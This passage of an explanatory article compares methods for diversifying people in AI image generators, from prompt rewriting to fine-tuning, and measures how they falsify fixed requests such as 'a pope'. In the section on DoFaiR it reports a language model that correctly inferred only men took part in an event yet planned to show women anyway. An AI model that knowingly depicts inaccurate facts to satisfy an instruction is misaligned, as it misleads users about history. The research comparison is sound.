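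OpenAI ran its demographic tests on the rewritten prompts rather than the finished pictures. It checked whether ChatGPT added race and gender to the prompts that needed them, and in what proportions. OpenAI published only combined scores, so the table doesn't separate the open prompts that ChatGPT wrongly left alone from the additions it should not have made.

OpenAI acknowledged the second kind of error, which it called "over-grounding". In one example, the rewriting step added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a fantasy scene about tiny potato kings, which was not supposed to have any people in it.

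Even an appropriate word can change more than it should. When OpenAI added "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, the blurred background changed as well as the man. Another prompt described a woman playing the violin next to a guitarist. Calling the guitarist Asian made the violinist look Asian too, although the prompt didn't specify her ethnicity. Calling the guitarist African did not have the same effect.

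Adding words to a prompt also works only if the generator follows them. In *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026) requested headshots of people who work in medicine and sorted the pictures into 16 groups by apparent gender, age and race. They made 1,000 pictures with each kind of prompt. When the prompt didn't mention demographics, the model HiDream-O1-Image produced only three of the groups, all young women. When the prompt told the model to pick a group at random, it produced five, again all women. But when the researchers chose the groups at random themselves and named one in each prompt, the pictures covered all 16 groups, and 97.4% matched the request.

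This is a good argument for a rewriting step, because ordinary software can make the random choices that the generator made badly, and the generator followed specific descriptions well. The advantage shrinks when a picture contains several people. Jiang and colleagues also asked for groups of three, with prompts that specified, for example, two women and one man, two of them young and one older, each of a different ethnicity. Only 21.9% of HiDream's pictures matched the combination in the prompt.

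Of the ways to add diversity, prompt rewriting is the easiest to inspect, because the changes are in plain language and outsiders can sometimes read them, as they did with DALL·E 3 and Gemini.

### The embedding

A developer can avoid stray words by leaving the prompt alone and changing the embedding instead. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, start with a small set of prompts that mention a group, such as "a lady playing computer". From the embeddings of these prompts they calculate which directions in the space of numbers separate one group from another. They then look for a projection P, a way of compressing an embedding that discards some directions and keeps others, by minimising

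−Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ · ‖BP‖²

Σ describes how the example embeddings vary, and B contains the direction associated with each group. The first term rewards preserving meaning, and the second penalises any remaining group information. A larger λ removes more group information but may also remove other content, much as giving calibration more weight makes a recommender's suggestions somewhat less relevant.

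When the system receives the firefighter prompt, it applies this projection to the embedding. The projection alone can produce people who look oddly neutral, such as a man with feminine features. Fu and colleagues therefore add some group information back at random, by shifting the embedding along the direction of a group. They draw the size of the shift from the values they found in their example prompts.

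Fu and colleagues tested the method on 100 occupations, with 12 images for each. Their fairness score is 0 if all the images show one group and 1 if every group has an equal share. For gender, the score rose from 0.167 to 0.560. The match between image and prompt fell slightly, from 0.785 to 0.771, and a measure of image quality fell from 0.574 to 0.541. Naming the groups in the prompts instead gave a fairness score of 0.732 and slightly higher image quality than the unmodified model. They treated this as an upper bound rather than a competing method, because someone had to write a separate prompt for each image. But a language model can write those prompts, as ChatGPT did for DALL·E 3.

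A later test found much less benefit. For race, Fu and colleagues had reported an increase in fairness from 0.193 to 0.389. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, ran FairImagen on 200 occupations and found an increase from 0.494 to 0.516, while their score for how well the pictures matched the prompt fell from 0.222 to 0.152. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Onoda and colleagues used a different classifier and pooled the pictures for all occupations before calculating fairness. They did, however, search for the settings that maximized FairImagen's fairness score.

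A user cannot see a change to the embedding, even in a chatbot that displays the prompt, because the prompt remains exactly as the user wrote it. Changing the embedding can also alter other parts of the picture. When Fu and colleagues corrected gender and race together for "CEO", the backgrounds and visual style became less consistent. They also report that FairImagen kept most pictures of historically male roles male, although the projection contains no rule about history.

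### The sampling steps

At each step of removing noise, a diffusion model normally makes two estimates, one with the prompt and one without it, and exaggerates the difference between them to push the picture towards the prompt. *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) adds a second push. For a picture of a firefighter, the software chooses at random, with equal probability, whether to steer towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the other way round. Changing the probabilities changes the target distribution, for example to 70% and 30%.

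Friedrich and colleagues ran the test on 150 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5, dividing them into those that skewed male and those that skewed female. In both groups, the median share of women moved to within four percentage points of 50%. Each new picture started from the same noise as the original, so the composition stayed much the same and mainly the person changed.

Fair Diffusion has to identify which prompts to correct. In the design that Friedrich and colleagues describe, it uses a lookup table of biased concepts and the instructions for each one. The table is a simple context gate, a component that determines for each request which attributes may vary. An occupation such as "firefighter" gets a correction only if someone has added it to the table.

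The coin toss also doesn't depend on what the picture would otherwise have shown, so the software may push towards "female person" when the model would have drawn a woman anyway. The method worked poorly with some prompts. "A photo of the face of a dishwasher" tended to produce pictures of the kitchen appliance, and instructions to show non-binary people gave unreliable results.

As with the embedding, the user's text stays the same and the user sees only the finished picture. The company running the model can see what the extra push changes by switching it off and repeating the request with the same starting noise. A customer who can only send prompts and receive pictures cannot make this comparison.

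### Choosing among finished pictures

The closest equivalent of re-ranking is to generate more pictures than the user requested and return a selection. Jiang and colleagues developed a way to do this without access to the generator's internals. Their basic method first draws a list of groups from the target distribution, such as "woman, man, man, woman" for four pictures. It then generates pictures until it has one for each place on the list, sorting them with an attribute classifier, a model that labels the apparent race or gender of the people shown.

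Unlike a recommender's candidates, each of these pictures costs money and computing time. For a single returned picture, the expected number of attempts is

Σ qᵢ / pᵢ

where qᵢ is the target share of group i and pᵢ is its share in what the generator produces. If a generator shows women in 10% of its pictures of firefighters and the target is 50%, the sum is 0.5/0.1 + 0.5/0.9, or about 5.6 attempts. If the generator never shows a woman, no number of attempts will be enough. Recommenders have the same problem when the candidate pool contains nothing from a minor genre.

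A developer can make far fewer attempts by accepting an approximate match to the target. Jiang and colleagues simulated a generator with eight groups, the rarest of which made up 3% of its output but 14% of the target. An exact match requires at least 4.7 attempts per returned picture (0.14/0.03). About two attempts per picture reduced the divergence from 0.187 to below 0.05, using the same kind of measure as Steck.

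Selection works better when combined with rewriting. Jiang and colleagues named a group in each prompt for a medical headshot, then selected 50 pictures from the results. They got very close to an even mix of all 16 groups. This took about three attempts per returned picture for two of the models and about five for the third. For the pictures of three people, selection could also use some pictures that didn't match their own prompts, because they sometimes had a combination that the target needed elsewhere.

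*Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation* (2025) describes another way to reduce computation. The method starts many pictures at once and discards the less promising ones while they are still partly noise. It scores a set by the quality of each picture and the differences between pairs, similar to maximal marginal relevance. It has no target for each demographic group, so pictures that differed only in colour or camera angle might count as varied.

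The user sees only the accepted pictures, which the generator made in the ordinary way, and may wait longer for them. The main weakness is the classifier, since its mistakes affect which pictures the user gets. OpenAI used a related method in DALL·E 3, but for sexual content rather than demographics. If a classifier flagged a picture as racy, the system resubmitted the prompt and steered the new picture away from whatever had triggered the classifier.

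### The model's weights

All the methods so far act each time a user makes a request. A developer can instead train the model to produce more varied people, for example by changing the training pictures. OpenAI's filters for sexual images had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, so for DALL·E 3 the company relaxed the broad filters and relied more on specific ones. OpenAI says this reduced the model's bias against generating women.

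Another way to add diversity is to fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further for a particular purpose. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a method intended to work even for occupations nobody had listed in advance. During training, the model generates a batch of pictures, and a classifier estimates the gender or race of each face. The software then works out which pictures should change so that the batch matches a target distribution with the least total alteration, and adjusts the model's weights accordingly. Two further terms in the training objective keep the pictures close to the originals and the faces realistic.

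Shen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. Before training, the average gap between the shares of men and women was 0.67, or a split of about 84 to 16. Training for gender alone reduced the gap to 0.23, or about 62 to 38. Training for gender and race together reduced it to 0.16, and the pictures matched their prompts at least as well as before.

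Correcting one attribute could change another. When Shen and colleagues trained for race alone, the gender gap rose slightly, from 0.67 to 0.74. When they trained for gender and race together, the share of older people in the pictures fell from 20.2% to 14.7%. Adding a target of 25% older people raised the share to 24.8%, but they could make this correction only because they had measured age.

The choice of weights to train also mattered. Adjusting the part of the network that draws the picture sometimes gave people poorer skin texture, and it produced some faces that the classifier labelled as one gender but that looked like the other to a human viewer. Shen and colleagues recommend adjusting the text encoder instead, or adding a few trained pseudo-words to the start of the prompt. Adding five pseudo-words reduced the gender gap to 0.24.

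The method of Onoda and colleagues uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates outputs and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Most such systems score each picture separately, which doesn't work for variety because no single picture of one person can show every group. Onoda and colleagues therefore score a batch:

G = Σ_d w_d · maxᵢ r_d(xᵢ)

Here r_d(xᵢ) is a classifier's score for how clearly picture xᵢ shows group d, and w_d is the weight on that group. The formula takes the highest score in the batch for each group and adds these scores together.

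Suppose two groups have equal weights, and two pictures both score 0.9 for the first group and 0.1 for the second. The batch scores 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. If the second picture instead scores 0.1 for the first group and 0.9 for the second, the batch scores 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. Each picture's credit is the amount the batch's score would drop without it, which is zero for each of the two similar pictures and 0.8 for each of the two different ones.

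If every picture clearly belongs to one group, the expected score is Σ_d w_d · [1 − (1 − q_d)ᵏ], where w_d is the weight of group d, q_d is its share, and k is the batch size. This has the same form as the coverage formula for intent-aware recommenders. Another picture of a common group adds little to the score, so training favours rare groups. With equal weights, the score is highest when every group has an equal share.

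Onoda and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on variations of "a photo of the face of a person" and tested it on 200 occupations, with 16 pictures for each. The fairness score for race, measured with a classifier they had not used in training, rose from 0.494 to 0.771, and the measures of image quality did not fall. The share of people classified as white fell from 56.6% to 27.2%, while the share classified as Black rose from 3.4% to 8.4%, still far below the target of 20%. The pictures were also less varied within each occupation than across all of them. Only 19% of the sets of 16 pictures included all five racial categories, up from 9%, compared with the 86% expected from a generator that produced each category equally often.

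Onoda and colleagues also checked for the potato-king problem by giving the model 80 prompts that did not mention people, such as landscapes, food and empty rooms. The model made eight pictures for each prompt, and a vision model found a person in 1.6% of them, compared with 2.2% before training. So the training had not taught the model to add people, although these prompts are a much easier test than crowned potatoes. Onoda and colleagues also warn that equal shares do not suit prompts whose context implies a particular group.

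Changing a model's weights to add diversity can make its pictures less diverse when the prompts differ from those used in training. Before training, the image generator FLUX.1-dev drew women in 91% of pictures for a sample of the training prompts, but men in 65% of pictures for the test occupations. Training on the first set of prompts therefore pushed the model towards showing more men. The new method left the share of men in the occupation pictures at 65%, and a rival method raised it to 71%. Training on occupations instead improved the gender balance.

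After training, the developer can merge the changes into the model's weights. The system then needs no extra pictures, hidden words or special sampling, so generating an image takes no more computation than before. However, this leaves no separate step to inspect or switch off. Measuring the method's effect requires both the old and new weights, which usually only the developer has. Even then, the comparison includes side effects such as the fall in the number of older people.

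### Native generation and thinking mode

In 2025 OpenAI moved image generation into GPT-4o, a language model that could produce images itself, and published an evaluation of its demographic bias. With DALL·E 3, ChatGPT sent a written prompt to a separate generator, so investigators could compare the user's words with the prompt the generator received. When one model both interprets the request and makes the image, there may be no such prompt to examine.

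ChatGPT Images 2.0 added another stage in April 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" in which the model can reason about a request, search the web and make several pictures from one prompt. This could help with diversity, because a model that plans four pictures of firefighters together can vary the people in them. It could also help with accuracy, because a model that looks up the German army of 1943 may be less likely to draw its soldiers inaccurately. The card does not report a test of either ability or discuss how the system varies the people it shows.

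The card does contain evidence that reasoning can greatly alter what the system draws. OpenAI sent the model prompts designed to produce forbidden images. Before any filtering, 22.0% of the pictures broke the rules in the ordinary mode, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode. The rate was lower in thinking mode because OpenAI had trained the model to turn such requests into safe ones. The same process could also change the race or gender of the people in a picture, although the card does not indicate that OpenAI has trained the model to do so.

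An adjustment of this kind would be hard to separate from the rest of the system. The reasoning that determines a soldier's race may also determine the uniform and the setting, and it may differ when the same request is repeated. An outside investigator would have to send the same prompt many times and count the people in the pictures, as Balestri did. Such a count can show that a model has a narrow default or varies an attribute it should not, but not whether the cause is the training data, later fine-tuning or an instruction that the company could easily delete.

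## Why does a method that suits "a doctor" fail on "a pope"?

A diversity layer needs a target distribution wherever a developer puts it. Steck's target for a recommender, p(g|u), depends on the user. The equivalent for an image generator is p(group | prompt), the share of each group for a given prompt. For "a doctor", a developer could defend several gender targets, including an even split and the real share of women among doctors. For "a pope", the only accurate target is 100% men. A layer that aims for an even split on both prompts is therefore reasonable for "a doctor" but inaccurate for "a pope".

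*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system that sets a separate target for each prompt. A language model looks up relevant demographic statistics and returns a set of shares, with sources and a confidence score. In the example for "doctor", the shares are 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. The software then writes a prompt for each group and samples from these prompts in the same proportions. Users can choose equal shares instead, which would be harmless for "a doctor" but would again produce female popes for "a pope".

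### Two safeguards that a context-blind layer lacks

A context-blind layer ignores the prompt's description of people. Friedrich and colleagues built one to compare with more careful methods. They simplified Fair Diffusion so that it steers gender and race at random for every prompt. They point out that this may suit "CEO" but not "pope".

Steck mixed a general target into each viewer's own and used β for the general target's weight. At β = 1, viewing history no longer matters and every viewer gets the same target. A context-blind layer likewise gives the prompts "a doctor" and "a pope" the same target.

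A context-blind layer also lacks the safeguard of relevance. At λ = 1, Steck's objective gives relevance no weight, so the algorithm builds the most calibrated list it can, as Corrêa da Silva and Jannach explain. A context-blind layer works as if λ were always 1, because nothing in it measures how well a woman fits the request for a pope.

A correct target of 100% men would have prevented the error even at λ = 1, because the best-calibrated set of four popes would then be four men. With the wrong target, a relevance score could still have kept the women out if it had enough weight. Suppose a system chooses four pictures for "a pope", with a relevance score of 1 for each man and 0 for each woman, and a mistaken target of half men and half women. The scores are invented, but the divergences follow from Steck's formula.

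| Men : women | Total relevance | Divergence from 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 : 0 | 4 | 1.959 |
| 3 : 1 | 3 | 0.141 |
| 2 : 2 | 2 | 0 |

If λ is below about 0.35, the best set is four men. Between about 0.35 and 0.88, it includes one woman, and above 0.88 it includes two. Steck recommended a fairly large λ for films and used 0.99 by default, which would give two women here.

A large λ is safer in a recommender because the candidate pool holds only high-scoring items, so even at λ = 1 every film on the list has been screened for relevance. A generator that picks "female" at random does so without a pool screened in this way.

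### What an even draw does to a fixed request

Suppose a layer picks a gender for each picture independently, with equal probability, and the generator always follows that choice. For "a doctor", a set of four pictures will include both men and women 87.5% of the time. For "a pope", the same procedure makes half the pictures wrong on average, and all four are right only 6.25% of the time (0.5⁴).

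Errors are more likely with race because there are more groups. DivBench uses four categories (African, East Asian, Indian and Western) and treats the race of a "Maasai person" as fixed. If a layer draws evenly from the four, three quarters of the pictures of a Maasai person will be wrong.

| What the request fixes | Chance that one picture is right | Chance that all four are right |
|---|---|---|
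| Gender, with two groups | 50% | 6.25% |
| Race, with four groups | 25% | 0.39% |
| Both | 12.5% | 0.02% |

The request for a German soldier of 1943 nearly determines both. At these odds, users would have needed only a few attempts to get a picture worth posting.

A layer that met its target more exactly would do even more damage. If it put two men and two women in every set of four, every set of doctors would be mixed, which improves on independent draws, but every set of popes would contain two errors.

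### Where the comparison with recommenders breaks down

A re-ranker can only choose items that exist, so even a bad film recommendation is a real film. If an editor used one to select photographs of popes from a news archive, with a target of 50% women, the selection would stay male because there are no real female popes to find. An empty category is a limitation for a film recommender, but here it keeps the selection accurate. A generator fills the empty category by inventing a picture, which can mislead someone about the Church.

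Selecting among a generator's finished pictures offers less protection against inaccuracy than selecting from an archive. Suppose a generator mistakenly shows a woman in 1% of its pictures of popes, and the selection step is set to return women in half of them. By the formula for expected attempts, the system would make an average of 0.5/0.01 + 0.5/0.99, or about 50, pictures for each one it returned. Most of the pictures it discarded would be accurate, and it would be using the extra computing time to find the generator's mistakes.

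A re-ranker also keeps the original relevance score while it adds variety, whereas prompt rewriting replaces the request itself. If the rewriting step turns "a pope" into "a South Asian woman dressed as the pope", the generator receives only the new text. Any later check that compares the picture with this text will give it a high score, because the picture matches the new prompt. The system has no record of the conflict with the original request unless it also keeps the user's words.

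Rewriting can even turn a fixed prompt into an open one. *Now add a walrus* (Willison, 2023) discusses leaked instructions for how ChatGPT should write prompts for DALL-E 3. One rule required it to state the descent and gender of each person in "ALL images with people". Another rule, intended to prevent pictures of real individuals, required it to replace "Pope" or "Dalai Lama" with "religious figure", and "king" or "queen" with "public figure". This second rule allowed ChatGPT to keep the person's gender but made no such exception for ancestry. A component that received only "religious figure" could not detect that the user had asked for a pope.

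The same instructions qualified the demand for variety by requiring ChatGPT to keep the prompt's original intent and make choices "grounded in reality". The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* noted that OpenAI had never confirmed the text, although different accounts produced the same wording. OpenAI did confirm in the system card that ChatGPT removed the names of public figures and added attributes to people, and acknowledged that rewriting "may alter the meaning of the prompt".

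An experiment on a different task suggests that hidden prompt rewriting can hinder someone who wants a particular picture. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked participants to make at least ten attempts at reproducing a target image. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting the prompts, and measured how closely the results resembled the target. Among the 1,893 participants analysed, DALL-E 3 produced closer matches than DALL-E 2, but the rewriting erased 58% of the improvement.

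The targets were business images, graphic designs and photographs of buildings, so the experiment does not measure demographic errors. It also does not show that rewriting is bad for open prompts, where the user has no exact picture in mind. But a user with a fixed request is in much the same position as these participants, and a rewriting step that adds plausible details can move the picture away from what the user wants.

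A developer can restore a relevance check by comparing the rewritten prompt with the original. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) describes a system that accepts a new prompt only if it brings the demographic mix closer to the target and preserves the meaning of the user's request. This should catch a rewrite that drops the pope, but it might not catch "a female pope", which is close in meaning to "a pope". To reject that prompt, the system would also need information about the Church's rule that a pope must be a man.

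An image generator has nothing like a viewing history to draw on, so its maker has to choose what demographic mix to aim for. OpenAI conceded that its choice for DALL-E 3 might not match the population of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region". Knowing the user better would help only with open prompts such as "a doctor". Someone's past requests might suggest which doctors they would like to see, but who was eligible to become pope doesn't depend on the user's preferences.

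The last difference is that a recommender normally shows each user a whole list, which can itself be varied. An image generator that returns only one picture can vary the doctor only from one request to the next, so no single user sees the mix.

Variety within one picture implies more about the facts than variety across several, because a picture of a group shows who was there together. A layer that assigns a different ancestry to each person can therefore misrepresent the group. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the US founding fathers as an example. Four portraits of modern American politicians could reasonably show four people of different races, but one picture of the founding fathers could not.

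### What a context gate changes

A search engine varies its results for "jaguar" because the word has several meanings. *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* (2022) points out that the user's purpose can be uncertain even when the meaning is clear. For example, a patient and a doctor might both search for the same Covid vaccine but need different information. Similarly, a request for "a doctor" leaves it unclear which person the user has in mind. A request for "a pope" may leave the century, the setting and the man's age open, but not his gender.

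A context gate tries to identify which attributes are open before the system varies them. Search engines had something similar long before Gemini. *Efficient Diversification of Web Search Results* (Capannini, Perego and colleagues, 2011) describes a method that uses records of past searches to decide when a query needs varied results. If people who search for "leopard" often go on to search for "leopard tank" or "leopard pictures", the query is probably ambiguous. The method counts a follow-up search only if it is common enough relative to the original query, and diversifies the results only if at least two qualify.

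The target comes from the same records. If 300 people had continued to "leopard pictures" and 100 to "leopard tank", the target would be 75% and 25%. This works for search because search aims to match what people want. It would work less well for a historical picture, since the facts don't depend on what earlier users requested.

Friedrich and colleagues instead used a language model's general knowledge. Their system has the model complete a sentence that begins "The face of a pope is that of a", with blanks for gender and ancestry. The model doesn't always give the same answer, so the system repeats the prompt several times and takes a majority vote. It then varies only the attributes that the answers leave open.

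Under OpenAI's rule for DALL-E 3, ChatGPT was also supposed to add attributes only when a prompt lacked detail. But a prompt can lack detail and still determine an attribute. "A pope" implies a man without stating a gender. Friedrich and colleagues observed that image generators themselves tended to do better with words like "firewoman", which state the attribute, than with words like "pope", which only imply it.

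No gate will classify every request correctly, and even a good one can make many more errors of one kind than the other. Suppose, using invented rates, that a service receives a million requests for pictures of people, and 2% of them fix the attribute that the layer varies. That makes 20,000 fixed requests and 980,000 open ones. If the gate misses 10% of the fixed requests, the layer varies people it shouldn't in 2,000 requests. If the gate also mistakes 5% of the open requests for fixed ones, 49,000 requests get the model's default when the layer should have varied them.

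| System | Fixed requests that the layer may falsify | Open requests left at the default |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity layer | 0 | 980,000 |
| Context-blind layer | 20,000 | 0 |
| Layer with a context gate | 2,000 | 49,000 |

Compared with the context-blind layer, the gate removes 90% of the risk to fixed requests and gives up 5% of the benefit for open ones. Even so, the open requests left at the default outnumber the missed fixed requests by more than 24 to one, because there were so many more open requests at the start. Most of the 2,000 missed requests would produce errors. If each returned four pictures, and each picture was equally likely to show a man or a woman, about 1,875 requests would return at least one false picture.

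A developer could make the gate more cautious. Suppose this cut the share of fixed requests it missed from 10% to 5%, but raised the share of open requests it wrongly froze from 5% to 10%. The layer would then vary 1,000 fewer fixed requests, but 49,000 more open requests would get the default. This would be worthwhile only if falsifying one fixed request were at least 49 times as bad as leaving one open request at the default.

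Public attention suggests that many people regard the rarer error as much worse, but that error also gets noticed because it is easier to spot. One picture is enough to show that a female pope is wrong, while under-diversification may be invisible until someone counts the people across many pictures. In one test by Onoda and colleagues, an unmodified version of FLUX.1-dev made 16 pictures of a bookkeeper. Any one of them would have been believable on its own, but a classifier labelled 13 of the people as women and three as men, and 12 as white and four as Latino.

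The posts about Gemini also came from people looking for failures. A user who wants to expose a diversity layer will ask for popes and Vikings, so requests like these probably made up a much larger share of the posts than of ordinary use. It is also easier to blame a company for a diversity layer, which it adds deliberately, than for the model's default output, which has no obvious author.

The more common error is not necessarily the one that matters more. Someone who asks for a doctor can still use a picture of a white doctor, but a teacher who asks for Wehrmacht soldiers can't use a picture of a multiracial unit. The harm from a narrow default comes mainly from repetition across many pictures, which a count of affected requests doesn't measure. Friedrich and colleagues found that most of the generators they tested had more trouble with under-diversification than with over-diversification,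 so the public argument about Gemini was a poor guide to which fault was more common.

### Why removing the layer does not restore accuracy

A developer could avoid the false popes by removing the diversity layer, but the generator would then rely on its defaults, which can also be wrong about history. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, tested three openly available models with prompts such as "A person listening to music in the 18th century". They combined 100 everyday activities with ten periods between the 17th and 21st centuries and generated 30,000 pictures. A classifier estimated the race and gender of the people shown.

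The models generally showed too many white people, though less so in scenes set in the 21st century. FLUX.1 Schnell also tended to show too many men, even for cooking and dining in periods when women probably did most of it. But it showed mostly women in scenes of education in the 17th and 18th centuries, when men were probably the majority.

"Too many" here means more than GPT-4o estimated for that activity and period. The researchers relied on its estimates because they had no historical records that covered every combination. They checked the estimates against published statistics for education, agriculture and work, and found an average error of 4.64 percentage points. That check covered only the period since the 19th century and used continents instead of race. The prompts also named no country, so the correct racial mix for "a person in the 17th century" is debatable. The results are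 better evidence of large distortions than of the exact size of any one error.

The models' other mistakes are easier to judge. They put headphones in the 18th century and a laptop in the 1930s, and neither was part of a diversity instruction.

Wan and colleagues asked image models to depict specific historical events for which there was a record of the racial groups that took part. Without any added instruction to diversify, Stable Diffusion 2.0 was right about whether each group was present only 63.7% of the time. DALL-E 3 was right 64.9% of the time, although OpenAI's own rewriting of the prompts may have affected that result.

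Removing hidden instructions can also make images more diverse, contrary to what critics of Gemini would expect. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) examines image generators that use a language model to interpret the prompt, together with a standard set of hidden instructions. With those instructions, the prompt "An actor" often produced white men. Deleting them reduced the bias, but replacing them with instructions adapted to each prompt reduced it more.

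A model's default can override a fixed attribute, such as a historical figure's race, even when the user states it. In March 2025 the Milwaukee Independent, a local news outlet, tried to use ChatGPT and DALL-E to make a portrait of Ezekiel Gillespie, a Black civil rights leader whose lawsuit secured the vote for Black men in Wisconsin in the 1860s. The prompts described a Black man, but the outlet reported that none of its 48 pictures showed him correctly. In some he was clearly white, and in others his race was unclear. The outlet had previously made pictures of Abraham Lincoln and Alexander Hamilton without this problem.

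Gemini had shown Black men as German soldiers, whereas DALL-E showed Gillespie, a Black man, as white. Both models got race wrong where it was a matter of fact, but DALL-E's error, unlike Gemini's, followed the usual tendency to depict people as white.

The case is still weak evidence about what happens without a diversity layer, because ChatGPT rewrites prompts before they reach DALL-E and the outlet did not publish a controlled comparison with that step removed. The article is also somewhat inconsistent, since it describes a complete failure but mentions that some results looked fairly close to Gillespie. The outlet treated ChatGPT's agreement that the system was biased as confirmation, but a chatbot's explanation of its own errors is unreliable.

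The Milwaukee Independent tried again with GPT-4o's image generation and got a recognisable portrait. It also made several scenes from his fight for the vote, including one in which white officials refuse him a ballot. Neither a uniform default nor a random draw for each person would reliably produce that scene, because it has to show a Black man and white officials together.

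## How much accuracy is lost, and can reading the context prevent it?

Generators don't follow diversity instructions reliably, so researchers have to measure how much accuracy is lost when they add one. Wan and colleagues made the first systematic attempt with DoFaiR, a test set of 756 entries. Each entry names a historical event and a group of people who took part in it, and lists the races or genders present in that group.

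### An answer key for history

Wan and colleagues asked GPT-4o for famous events from various periods and cultures and for the groups of people involved. They searched Wikipedia for passages about the race or gender of each group. From these passages, GPT-4o labelled the dominant race or gender and every race or gender involved. After discarding unsupported answers and balancing the cultures, the researchers had 600 entries on race and 156 on gender.

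Two student volunteers checked 130 of the entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct. They worked mainly from the passages that GPT-4o had cited, so they tested its reading of those passages more than the historical facts. The published totals also contain a small error, since they list 156 gender entries but report that men took part in 158.

To test a generator, the researchers asked it for the faces of representative people from each group. FairFace, an attribute classifier, then found the faces in each picture and labeled each face with a gender and one of seven races. Three of the four scores compare these labels with the record. N, the number of possible groups, is seven for race and two for gender.

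Dominant accuracy = average of (groups correctly dominant + groups correctly not dominant) / N

Involved accuracy = average of (groups correctly present + groups correctly absent) / N

Excess diversity = average of (groups in the picture − groups in the record) / N

Perfect pictures would score 100% on both kinds of accuracy and zero on excess diversity, which Wan and colleagues call "factual diversity divergence". The remaining score is a version of F1, a standard measure that penalises both false additions and omissions:

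F1 = 2T / (2T + F + M)

T is the number of groups correctly shown, F the number wrongly shown and M the number missing. The researchers calculate this separately for the groups present and the groups absent, then combine the results.

Suppose the record lists only white people, and a picture shows five white faces, one Black face and one East Asian face. Dominant accuracy is 100%, because most of the faces are white. Involved accuracy is 5/7, or 71%, and excess diversity is 2/7, or 29%. F1 for the groups present is 2 / (2 + 2), or 0.5. Showing three Black faces instead of one would give the same scores, because one face is enough for a group to count as present.

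### What the instruction cost

Wan and colleagues ran each prompt unchanged and with each of two diversity instructions from earlier research. One asked for people "from diverse racial groups" (or gender groups). The other, less direct, asked for a picture as if anyone could have had the role "irrespective of their skin color or races". Both instructions are probably cruder than a commercial diversity layer.

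For race, DALL·E 3's involved accuracy fell from 64.9% to 56.6% with the direct instruction and 56.4% with the indirect one. Stable Diffusion 2.0's fell less, from 63.7% to 58.6% and 60.8% respectively, possibly because the model follows instructions less closely. If so, better generators would be more vulnerable to a bad instruction.

The added diversity was sometimes accurate. The instructions increased the number of racial groups in 54.7% of DALL·E 3's cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those. In the rest, the new picture must have gained at least one group that had really taken part. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, because DALL·E 3 generated a new picture each time.

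For gender, the indirect instruction lowered DALL·E 3's involved accuracy from 78.4% to 69.7%. The results for the direct instruction are unreliable because all four of DALL·E 3's scores match Stable Diffusion's to the second decimal place. This looks like a copying error, and it is also in the revised version of the paper.

Wan and colleagues report an overall 11.03% fall in accuracy and a 181.66% rise in excess diversity. The rise in excess diversity is the mean of 57% for race and 307% for gender. The gender figure is so high mainly because excess diversity for gender started at only 5.2%.

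### Adding the facts back

Wan and colleagues tried three remedies, each of which added something to the diversity instruction. The first told a language model to think step by step about the request. The second had a language model state from memory who took part in the event and turn this into guidance for the image generator. The third gave the language model relevant Wikipedia passages first. They call the last two, which supply facts, "fact-augmented intervention". They tested the remedies only on DALL·E 3, because long prompts made Stable Diffusion produce distorted pictures.

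| Prompt to DALL·E 3 (race) | Involved accuracy | Groups wrongly shown per picture | Groups wrongly left out per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Direct instruction | 56.6% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Direct, with step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Direct, with facts from memory | 66.1% | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Direct, with retrieved facts | 68.6% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
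| Indirect instruction | 56.4% | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Indirect, with step-by-step reasoning | 62.9% | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Indirect, with facts from memory | 60.9% | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Indirect, with retrieved facts | 69.5% | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the published scores. Involved accuracy depends on the sum of the two kinds of error, and excess diversity depends on the difference between them, so the two scores together determine the number of errors of each kind.

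On average, the diversity instructions added roughly two-thirds of a false group per picture and restored very few of the groups that DALL·E 3 had left out. Retrieved facts removed about one false group per picture, which made the pictures more accurate than they had been with no diversity instruction.

Step-by-step reasoning recovered most of the lost accuracy for race, although Wan and colleagues describe it as a failure. It did much worse for gender, raising involved accuracy under the indirect instruction only from 69.7% to 71.8%, compared with 79.3% with retrieved facts. They observed that the language model could correctly infer that only men had taken part in an event, then plan how to include women anyway because the instruction asked for diversity. A context gate avoids this conflict between the facts and the instruction by determining which attributes are open to variation before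 any instruction to diversify is applied.

The test favored the retrieval method. Wan and colleagues built the method's search queries in the same way as the queries for the answer key, and both the method and the key drew on Wikipedia. A real service would also get requests about people whom Wikipedia barely covers or whose race it doesn't mention.

### Why the scores are so low

Even without a diversity instruction, DALL·E 3 was wrong about an average of 2.5 of the seven racial groups. OpenAI's prompt rewriting may be partly responsible. If it was already adding ethnicities to the prompts, the researchers measured the effect of adding a second diversity instruction to a hidden first one. But Stable Diffusion 2.0, which doesn't rewrite prompts, had almost the same accuracy without a diversity instruction, so rewriting is unlikely to be the main explanation.

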